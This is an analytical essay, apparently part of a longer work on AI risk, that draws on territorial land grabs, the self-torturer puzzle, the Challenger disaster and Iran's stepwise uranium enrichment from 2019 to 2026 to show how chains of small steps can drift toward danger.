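In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops left empty in the cold months. India had made a similar move on the Siachen Glacier in 1984, and Pakistan had never managed to undo it. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the Pakistani planners seem to have thought this would keep India from escalating. But the posts overlooked the highway that supplied Indian forces farther north. India discovered the intrusion in May 1999 and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered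 its pilots to stay on its side of the line. It lost more than 500 soldiers. On 4 July, under American pressure, Pakistan agreed to withdraw.

Zhenbao, which the Russians call Damansky, is an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both China and the Soviet Union claimed. Their patrols had scuffled there before, but on 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards and killed about 30 of them. Two weeks later the Soviets used armour, artillery and rockets in a larger battle, and over the summer they hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites. China agreed to talks that autumn. Mao's motive is still disputed, and he may have cared more about warning Moscow off than about gaining the island, so Zhenbao is a doubtful example of a land grab. Despite the Soviet response, China kept the island in practice, and a 1991 border agreement confirmed its possession.

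### What a taker could have known

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that states seizing land have increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison, where they are less likely to provoke a war. A state can check beforehand whether a place meets both conditions, whether its border is ambiguous, and how useful it is to the defender. It can also try to take the land without killing anyone.

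| | Falklands | Kargil | Zhenbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 1,800 | none at the posts | none |
| Defending force | fewer than 100 troops | none in winter | patrols |
| Defenders killed in the first move | none | none when troops occupied the posts | about 30 |
| Military value to the defender | low | high | low |
| Response | war | fighting confined to one side of the line | border battles and nuclear hints |
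| Reversed? | yes | yes | no |

All three places had few people or none, and no strong garrison. A response was fairly easy to foresee at Zhenbao, because of the ambush, and at Kargil, because of the road below the posts. The Falklands are harder to explain this way, because almost everything Argentina could observe suggested that Britain would let the islands go.

Kofman thinks states that seize territory pay much less attention to the military balance than American defence planners assume, and instead bet on how much the other side cares. Pakistan moved against a stronger India, and Argentina against a stronger Britain, because each thought the defender would not fight.

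A defender may not know how much it cares about a step until an opponent has taken it. In 1980 the British government explored giving Argentina sovereignty over the Falklands in return for a long lease, but two years later it went to war for them. Nigel Gould-Davies, who writes on Russian foreign policy, argues that red lines are almost never fixed, because what governments say and even believe they would not accept can change quickly. His example is President Barack Obama, who in 2012 called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later, after a large chemical attack, Obama did not carry out the strikes he had threatened.

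The findings about low population and the absence of a garrison are therefore useful for estimating odds, but poor guides to any single case. The taker can study the territory in advance, but it has to guess how the defender will react, and the defender may not know either.

### Tripwires

Clearer public threats can leave much of this uncertainty in place. In *When Redlines Fail*, written in February 2022 as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers warned that an adversary can ignore a public red line, forcing the government that drew it to carry out its threat or look weak. A public threat can also provoke the other side into resisting. And if a government punishes its adversary before the line is crossed, the adversary has less reason to stop. They therefore advised against sanctions in advance and proposed making them as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light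 as possible if it did not. Russia invaded later that month.

Altman prefers *tripwires*, small forces that a defender stations where an attacker would have to fight them. A tripwire is too weak to hold the ground, but an attack on it would kill soldiers, and their government would find it very hard to do nothing. Altman's precedent is West Berlin. Schelling asked what 12,000 Allied troops could do there against the Soviet army, and answered that they could die in such a way that the fighting would not stop there.

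In the terms of Maass's model, a tripwire turns a small step into a large one, since the attacker can no longer take the land without killing the defender's soldiers. It also removes some of the weaknesses of a declared line, because soldiers occupy a definite place and nobody can mistake an attack on them for a harmless act such as repairing a bridge.

A small party of Royal Marines on the Falklands was something like a tripwire, but it was too weak to deter Argentina, and the invaders captured it without killing anyone. An invader may therefore be able to avoid setting off a tripwire if it brings enough troops and shows enough restraint.

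Kofman also favours small garrisons. Sweden placed a small force on Gotland, and Russia put troops on the Kuril Islands, which Japan claims. He calls such measures correct but not foolproof. States that seize territory tend to choose places where it is hard to station a tripwire force, such as uninhabited islands and mountain passes. He expects extra forces to add less and less after the first deployment.

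Placing a tripwire can also provoke the fight it is supposed to prevent. Altman warns that the deployment may itself be a fait accompli, since it changes the situation on disputed ground without the other side's consent. The choice of troops is also a problem, because local allied troops may not be enough to deter a great power and American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

Altman regards the lack of a Japanese tripwire on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as a serious vulnerability. Japan could put troops there, but China might treat that as the first hostile move. If Japan waits, he argues, it will gradually lose the chance to deploy them as China grows stronger.

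## Why a chain of reasonable steps can end badly

Salami tactics require one party to gain at another's expense. But a person with no rival and nobody deceiving him can also reach an outcome he would never have chosen, through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Philosophers study this with a puzzle about a man turning up a dial, which grew out of a much older puzzle about a heap of sand.

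### The heap and the dial

The older puzzle is the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements can apply the second one 999,999 times and conclude that a single grain is a heap.

The natural reply is to reject the second statement, but that seems to imply that removing one particular grain ends the heap, and no grain looks like a good candidate. Philosophers called epistemicists accept that there is such a grain and hold that nobody can know which one it is. Others answer that "heap" has a range of borderline cases with no exact beginning or end.

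The sorites is about what to call a thing, and in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) the philosopher Warren Quinn asked a similar question about what to do. A man, the "self-torturer", agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting, for $10,000 each time. He may never turn it back, but at the start of each week he can try any settings he likes before the dial returns to its place, so he knows what the higher ones feel like.

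The argument then runs as follows:

1. He feels no difference in comfort between any setting and the next.
2. He cares only about comfort and money, and each advance pays $10,000.
3. So at every setting he has good reason to advance.
4. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.
5. So a man who acts on a good reason every week ends up somewhere he likes less than the place he started.

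The pain at setting 1,000 need not be extreme at any one moment. But as White (2015) notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the self-torturer will have to bear it for the rest of his life.

He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are circular. The standard theory of rational choice treats circular preferences as irrational. Quinn thought these preferences were perfectly ordinary and that the theory should change.

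### Whether imperceptible steps are harmless

Many critics reject the first premise. Arntzenius and McCarthy, in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), imagine that the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders, describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then checks how often he used each description at each setting. He describes 0 and 1,000 quite differently, so the frequencies must differ between at least two neighbouring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. He should take that as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he can't feel the difference when he compares the two directly.

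Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), argue that the first premise (no single advance of the dial changes how the man feels) contradicts the fourth (setting 1,000 is painful). If the first were true, setting 1 would feel like 0, setting 2 like 1, and so on, and setting 1,000 would be painless. They compare the man to a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. Most small increases don't change the display, but if they continue, one of them will turn it from 0 to 1.

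Suppose he can put a price on the pain, and that the price in dollars is 20 times the square of the setting.

| Setting | Money received | Price of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 300 | $3,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

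The first advance adds $20 worth of pain, the advance from 250 to 251 adds $10,020, and the last one adds $39,980, so he should stop at 250. The exact prices don't matter much. If avoiding the pain at 1,000 is worth more than $10 million, the average advance does more than $10,000 of harm, so at least one must do more harm than the $10,000 it pays. He also doesn't need to stop at exactly 250, since going 50 settings too far loses him only $50,000.

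This calculation assumes that every level of pain has a price. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They think money can compensate most people for pain up to some vague limit, but no amount would be enough beyond it. They also think the puzzle remains even if the self-torturer can feel each advance. It seems reasonable to accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum, and just as reasonable to refuse lifelong agony no matter how large the sum.

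Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this version of the puzzle to a common mental shortcut. When two options differ slightly in one respect and clearly in another, people tend to ignore the slight difference. At each of a thousand steps, the self-torturer sees two similar levels of pain and a $10,000 difference in money, so he decides on the money alone. The psychologist Amos Tversky got experimental subjects to express circular preferences by offering them choices arranged in this way. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

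The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, but it fails when somebody has arranged the options in a long series of similar pairs. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the self-torturer compare each setting with 0 instead, taking the settings out of order so that he isn't tempted to compare neighbours. At 0, he might want $60,000 to give up the chance of moving to setting 11 but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, which makes 11 the better setting. He should stop at the setting he would want the most money to give up.

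### Stopping without a best place to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman believe there may be no best place to stop. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book, which they call a *vague project* because no particular moment of work is necessary to finish it. Reading one more newspaper article will never keep the writer from finishing, but if he reads another whenever he would like to, he won't write the book. His pattern of choices is at fault, even though no single choice need be irrational.

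The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good deal of money and living a life fairly free of pain, and he has to carry out both acceptably. He has reason not to stop near the beginning, because he would make too little money, and reason to stop well before the end, because of the pain. He can stop anywhere in between, so stopping at 26 is not a mistake even if 25 or 27 would have been just as acceptable.

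On this view it matters that the self-torturer faces a series of choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who already has a sore back and is offered $100,000, just once, to take an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He can reasonably accept, even if his pain is already at a level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped. They also imagine a self-torturer who forgets each advance and doesn't know more will follow. He acts reasonably every week and still ends in agony, but someone who remembers and foresees the whole series has no such excuse.

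On their account, the self-torturer must stop in time, but the account doesn't identify any setting at which he must stop immediately, so it is little help to someone already halfway up the dial. Quinn recommended choosing a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keeping to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman added that someone who abandons this plan should expect to continue all the way to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person might go one setting past the plan and then stop, with more money and no regrets.

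White accepts that making a plan is good practical advice, but he doesn't think this advice explains the mistake. A man who never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000 has broken no rule about keeping plans, yet he has plainly gone wrong. White therefore judges the self-torturer by a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. Someone already at setting 400 can ask what limit he ought to have chosen at setting 0, and stop if he has reached it.

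Duncan MacIntosh argues that a man whose preferences really are circular should go all the way, because at every setting he would be worse off staying there. Andreou, in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2015), disagrees, though she points out that circular preferences leave no setting ranked lowest. She argues that going all the way is a mistake because the man himself judges some outcomes terrible and others acceptable, and that judgement doesn't depend on comparing neighbouring settings. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that vague projects may just be new examples of the sorites paradox, in which case they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

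### Vague boundaries and unknown ones

The harm from going one step too far depends on the kind of boundary. A boundary is *vague* if no exact point separates the two sides, as with a heap or an acceptable amount of pain. It is *unknown* if an exact point exists but nobody knows where it is, like the edge of a cliff in fog.

Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate the difference with two hypotheses about how smoking causes cancer. Under the first, each cigarette does a little damage, and the damage accumulates. Under the second, each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the smoker would run a 10 per cent risk over 100 cigarettes and a 63 per cent risk over 1,000, though the thousandth would be no more dangerous than the first. They conclude that, in that case, a smoker with stable preferences would be rational under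 the standard theory only if they always smoked or never did. They find this too strict, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and gives up also seems rational.

Research can't find the exact point where a vague boundary is crossed, because there isn't one, and no single step does much harm. The sensible course is to pick a limit well inside the acceptable range and keep to it. Somebody can always ask why the limit on the dial is 250 and not 251. There is no good answer, but the same question would apply to any other limit, and raising it each time somebody asks would eventually take it to the top of the dial.

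When the location of a boundary is unknown, the risk of each step has to be calculated. Suppose the edge of a cliff is equally likely to lie at any of 100 steps, each step earns 12.5, and going over the edge loses 1,000. The first step has an expected loss of 10, so it is worth taking. After 21 safe steps, the edge must be among the remaining 79. The expected loss from the next step is then 12.7, so the walker should stop. By that point he has run a 21 per cent chance of falling. If a survey showed that the edge lay somewhere beyond step 60, he could take 60 steps with no risk. Information about the edge is therefore valuable, and a margin of safety matters much more than it does on the dial.

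Epistemicists would say that every vague boundary is really a sharp one whose location is unknown. This makes little practical difference if no test could ever find the boundary and crossing it causes no sudden harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman similarly argue that a decisive step nobody could identify has no bearing on what it is rational to do.

Sometimes harm increases gradually and people also don't know at what point it becomes serious. In Quinn's puzzle, the self-torturer can find out through weekly trials, by feeling setting 1,000 and then going back. Nobody can try out the danger point in AI and then go back, and a policy suited to gradually increasing harm could fail badly if the harm rose suddenly.

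### The rolling baseline

The self-torturer uses a *rolling baseline* when he compares each setting only with the one before, instead of with a fixed starting point. Schelling's child at the water's edge does the same. The error is easy to see when each step has a measurable size. Suppose each of fifty steps raises some hazard by 2 per cent.

| Steps taken | Rise since the previous step | Rise since the start |
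|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 25 | 2% | 64% |
| 35 | 2% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 169% |

If each step raises the hazard by 2 per cent, the increases compound, and after fifty steps the hazard is about 2.7 times what it was. It would only have doubled if each step had added 2 per cent of the original amount.

A reviewer who approves any step that adds less than 5 per cent will approve all fifty steps, and would approve another fifty after that. A reviewer who allows a total rise of 20 per cent above the starting level will stop the series at the tenth step. Both rules need the same measurements and differ only in whether they compare each new level with the previous one or with the starting level.

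Rolling comparisons can also fail to detect gradual change when tests are imprecise. A test that can't detect a change smaller than 5 per cent will find no difference between any two neighbouring steps, but it could detect the 6 per cent rise across three steps. An AI developer that tests each new model only against its predecessor could miss a large change for the same reason.

Comparing a step with the one before is the right way to find out what that step did, but it doesn't show whether the total is acceptable. Measuring growth from a fixed baseline isn't enough either, because a hazard that grows 2.7 times is still tiny if it started at one in a million, but reaches 27 per cent if it started at 10 per cent. People need to know the level as well as the growth, and they have to keep the original measurements in a form that allows a fair comparison.

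### Drift and the Challenger launches

*Drift* is movement toward a danger point through many separate decisions, with no plan to get there unnoticed. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were supposed to seal each joint, and the original design did not allow for any gas damage to them.

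On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring in one of the boosters by 0.053 inches. Tests later showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. When erosion appeared again in 1984, engineers accepted it as within that margin. They also counted on the secondary ring as a backup. In January 1985, after an unusually cold night, soot got past the primary ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, judged this undesirable but acceptable. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in another type of joint and damaged the secondary ring behind it. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed.

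Each time there was a technical argument for flying the shuttle again, but NASA had gone from accepting no damage to accepting damage to both O-rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because its fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named this process the *normalization of deviance*. A group finds a departure from its standards, examines it, decides that it is tolerable, and then treats it as normal when it happens again. Vaughan argued that the disaster came from a mistake, not misconduct. As Psych Safety summarises the book, she found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, although the accepted account had been that managers under schedule pressure knowingly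 overrode their engineers. Her later chapter *System Effects* adds that the shuttle was still experimental and that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so O-ring damage didn't stand out as a warning.

The events of the night before the launch are harder to fit into this account. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a teleconference held because forecasters expected a low of 22°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. At least one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had not come to see the damage as normal. Six months earlier, he had warned his company in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe.

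The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture leaves out power, which let managers who wanted to launch overrule engineers who did not. The final step was also a large one. The air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than for any previous flight, so the record of safe returns gave little reason for confidence. Vaughan's account works well for the years from 1981 to 1985, when engineers themselves accepted one kind of damage after another, while Perrow's objection applies better to the night before the launch. But the two are compatible, because the earlier decisions meant that the engineers had to prove a familiar problem had become too dangerous to fly with.

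NASA went through a similar sequence with the insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launches. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights without disaster, and managers came to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return sixteen days later, killing all seven crew members.

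## A nuclear precedent: Iran's stepwise uranium enrichment

Unlike NASA, which drifted without a rival, Iran enriched uranium in front of several, and inspectors measured almost every step. Between 2019 and 2025 it raised the purity of its uranium from a level suited to reactor fuel to one close to weapons grade, without taking anything from another state. This is the closest precedent for a government gradually approaching a dangerous capability inside its own borders.

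Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both.

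In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. In return the other parties lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran complied. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later, the IAEA (2019) still found no enrichment above 3.67 per cent.

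### The steps from 2019 to 2025

Iran announced its first breaches in advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, President Hassan Rouhani said on 8 May 2019 that Iran no longer accepted the limit on its uranium stock, and that in 60 days it would also exceed the purity limit unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief. On 1 July the IAEA measured the stock at 205.0 kg, about 1 per cent over the limit. A week later Iran told the IAEA that it was enriching to about 4.5 per cent.

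These steps brought little response. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said he was "deeply worried", but the Saudi Gazette's *IAEA confirms Iran exceeds enriched uranium stockpile limit* (2019) reported that Britain still backed the deal. Davenport (2020) noted in *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* that the stock was still growing a year later, though Iran continued to let the inspectors work.

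The larger steps began in 2021.

| Date | Iran's step | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | passes the 300 kg and 3.67% limits | American sanctions on oil exports |
| January 2021 | enriches to 20% at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist |
| February 2021 | ends the extra inspections agreed in 2015 | a deadline in an Iranian law passed after the killing |
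| April 2021 | enriches to 60% at Natanz, its main site | an explosion that cut the power at Natanz |
| June 2022 | removes the IAEA's cameras | a censure by the IAEA's board |
| November 2022 | enriches to 60% at Fordow | another censure |
| December 2024 | speeds up 60% production at Fordow | another censure |
| June 2025 | announces a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | a finding that Iran was in breach of its obligations |

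Most of the steps in the table followed some act of pressure. Saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli, struck Natanz on 11 April 2021, and the IAEA dates Iran's production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent from 14 April. In some cases the pressure may have determined only the timing, because engineers need time to prepare a new way of running a plant. Sanctions, sabotage and censure did not reverse any of the steps, and the talks that began in Vienna in April 2021 ended without an agreement.

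In December 2024, Iran began feeding the Fordow centrifuges with uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Output there rose to over 34 kg a month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Because the purity of the product stayed at 60 per cent, anyone watching only for a higher percentage would have missed the change.

Iran had 274.8 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in February 2025 and 408.6 kg in May. The IAEA estimated in its next quarterly report that Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was then 9,874.9 kg, nearly 49 times the 2015 limit.

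### Why the percentages mislead

Purity is the figure that governments and newspapers usually quote. It is a poor guide to how much of the work remains, which engineers measure in *separative work units* (SWU). The physicist Paul Dirac introduced the idea in 1941. As Jeremy Bernstein's *SWU for You and Me* (2009) explains, the unit usually isn't one of energy, despite its name. It measures how much separating the centrifuges have to do, and its formula rests on a "value function":

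V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235, written as a fraction. An enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, called *tails*. The separative work is

SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f),

where x_p, x_w and x_f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed. No uranium disappears, so F = P(x_p − x_w)/(x_f − x_w) and W = F − P.

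Take 1 kg of uranium at 5 per cent, made from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) with tails of 0.3 per cent. The plant needs 11.44 kg of feed and leaves 10.44 kg of tails. The value function is 2.650 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 2.65 + 60.23 − 55.68 = 7.20 SWU. That kilogram contains only 50 g of uranium-235, so the work comes to 144 SWU per kilogram of uranium-235. The same calculation for other levels gives:

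| Purity | Uranium that holds 1 kg of uranium-235 | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140.6 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27.2 kg | 127 | 59% |
| 5% | 20 kg | 144 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 kg | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | 1.7 kg | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.1 kg | 214 | 100% |

Most of the work in enriching uranium is removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 comes out early. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with almost 140 kg of other uranium. At 5 per cent enrichment it comes with 19 kg, at 20 per cent with 4 kg and at 60 per cent with less than 1 kg. Going from 5 to 20 per cent therefore takes more than twice as much work as going from 20 to 60, although it raises purity by 15 points rather than 40.

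Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, the most the 2015 agreement allowed, takes 59 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the limit on purity gave little protection by itself. The limit on quantity gave more, because the permitted stock held about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one weapon.

Some sources say that uranium at 60 per cent is 99 per cent of the way to weapons grade. That figure comes from Rob Goldston, a physicist who wrote for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that Iran had spent about 55,330 SWU on its 60 per cent stock and needed only 564 more to bring it to 90 per cent. The 55,330 figure fits tails of 0.3 per cent. The 564 figure fits a final stage with tails of 20 per cent, which discards about a seventh of the uranium-235. With tails of 0.3 per cent throughout, the last stage would take about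 1,330 SWU, or 2.4 per cent of the total.

Each figure is correct under its own assumptions. A country in a hurry has little reason to extract the last uranium-235 from its waste. *Another Dirac* (2010) makes a similar point about the start of the process, where leaving more uranium-235 in the waste can be worthwhile if feed is plentiful.

### How breakout time fell

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kg enriched to 90 per cent. The 2015 agreement left Iran with a capacity of roughly 5,000 separative work units a year. With tails (the leftover uranium) at 0.3 per cent, a plant of that capacity would need about 350 days starting from natural uranium and 100 days starting from 5 per cent. It would need 34 days from 20 per cent and 8 days from 60 per cent, or 4 if the tails were 20 per cent. These figures ignore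 the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

Iran also added centrifuges. By June 2025 it had over 20,000 installed at its declared enrichment plants, many of them much faster than the old models. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) estimated that Fordow alone could turn Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium into 174 kg of weapons-grade uranium in three weeks, enough for seven bombs.

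To get a bomb after breakout, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape it, and build a device that would detonate it. In May 2025 the IAEA found that the equipment for making uranium metal at Isfahan was ready to run, but that Iran had put no nuclear material into it.

The 90 per cent level is not a sharp line, because a country can use uranium enriched to 60 per cent directly in a weapon, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) pointed out. Such a bomb would need more material and be harder to deliver, but Iran could have skipped the last stage of enrichment.

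Short breakout times also made inspections less useful. The IAEA was visiting Iranian sites almost daily, so it would probably have noticed a dash for weapons-grade uranium within days. But governments would then have had only days to agree on a response and carry it out.

### Why force came in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for more than four years.

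Israel had earlier set a much lower red line. At the United Nations in September 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran must not collect enough uranium enriched to about 20 per cent to make a bomb. Iran stayed below that amount by converting part of its stock to oxide, and an interim deal followed in 2013. After 2021 Iran far exceeded the amount, holding 606.8 kg at 20 per cent by February 2025, and Israel had still not bombed the enrichment plants.

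By the time of the attack, the war that began in Gaza in 2023 had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such a strike, and Israeli raids in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences. In terms of Maass's model, Israel now stood to lose less by retaliating. Netanyahu later said that he gave the order to prepare the attack in November 2024. If so, he gave it before Iran sped up production at Fordow.

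Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and talks began on 12 April. On 31 May, with no deal in sight, the IAEA reported the larger stock. PBS News' *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says* (2025) called it a sensitive time. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day.

That finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating, and not the purity of its uranium, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In the days before the attack, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, raised both matters with the board. His statement of 9 June (IAEA, 2025) also warned of the "rapid accumulation" of highly enriched uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched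 to 60 per cent had grown by almost half in just over three months, adding enough for about one more bomb each month. So the enrichment was a reason to attack, but it doesn't explain why Israel waited until 2025.

### Three readings of Iran's conduct

On one reading, Iran moved towards a bomb in small steps, and this worked until it misjudged how much its enemies would accept. The sequence looks like salami tactics, with each new enrichment level becoming the starting point for the next dispute. By 2025, a rival that compared each report only with the last one had already accepted almost all the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium. But this reading doesn't easily explain why Iran spent four years at 60 per cent. A government determined to get a bomb had little reason to stop when the remaining enrichment would have taken days or weeks.

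On another reading, Iran wanted sanctions relief, and each step added pressure to grant it. This fits the early years best. Rouhani set a deadline and attached a demand to it, as Schelling said a state must do if it wants to compel another to act. In an agency report that SpaceWar carried in July 2019, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran had set out its intentions "very clearly". Iran also publicized its steps, which doesn't fit salami tactics well. But removing the cameras in 2022 is harder to explain as bargaining. It left gaps in the record of Iran's centrifuges that the IAEA says nobody can fill, so Iran gave up some of its ability to prove later that it was keeping a new agreement.

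The remaining explanation is that Israel and the United States attacked for reasons other than Iran's latest enrichment steps, including Hezbollah's weakness and the failure of the talks. The order Netanyahu says he gave in November 2024 is the best evidence for this.

These explanations can all be partly true. Iran seems to have begun by bargaining and then found that being close to a bomb was useful in itself, as a deterrent and as something to trade. It may have expected to avoid bombing because earlier steps had not led to it, and underestimated how far its own defences had deteriorated. Its intentions are still in dispute. The Institute for Science and International Security claimed in early 2025 that weapons work was advancing out of the inspectors' sight. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and in 2026 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms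 control expert, told Scientific American that there was no evidence it was close to one.

### What followed the strikes

The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. The attacks also ended the IAEA's measurements. The agency had planned to inspect the new Isfahan site on 13 June, but cancelled when the bombing began. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but that same month Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded an account of the missing uranium.

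On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium (PBS News, 2026). The next day the United States and Israel began a second, much larger war against Iran. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The most intense fighting wound down in April.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, with the IAEA watching, as part of a final agreement. Grossi said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The IAEA's November 2026 report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), gives both dates.

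In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

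By November the inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they could not locate the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent uranium remains at one site. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants. On 29 November The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rejecting inspections while the threat of attack continued.

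The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* argues that Iran will keep its nuclear expertise, and probably its key materials, whatever the outcome of the war. In terms of Maass's model, the chance that force would reverse the step was lower than it looked. Bombs could wreck the centrifuges, but most of the enrichment work was already done, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium are easy to move. If the stock has survived, Iran needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade.

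### How far the comparison with AI goes

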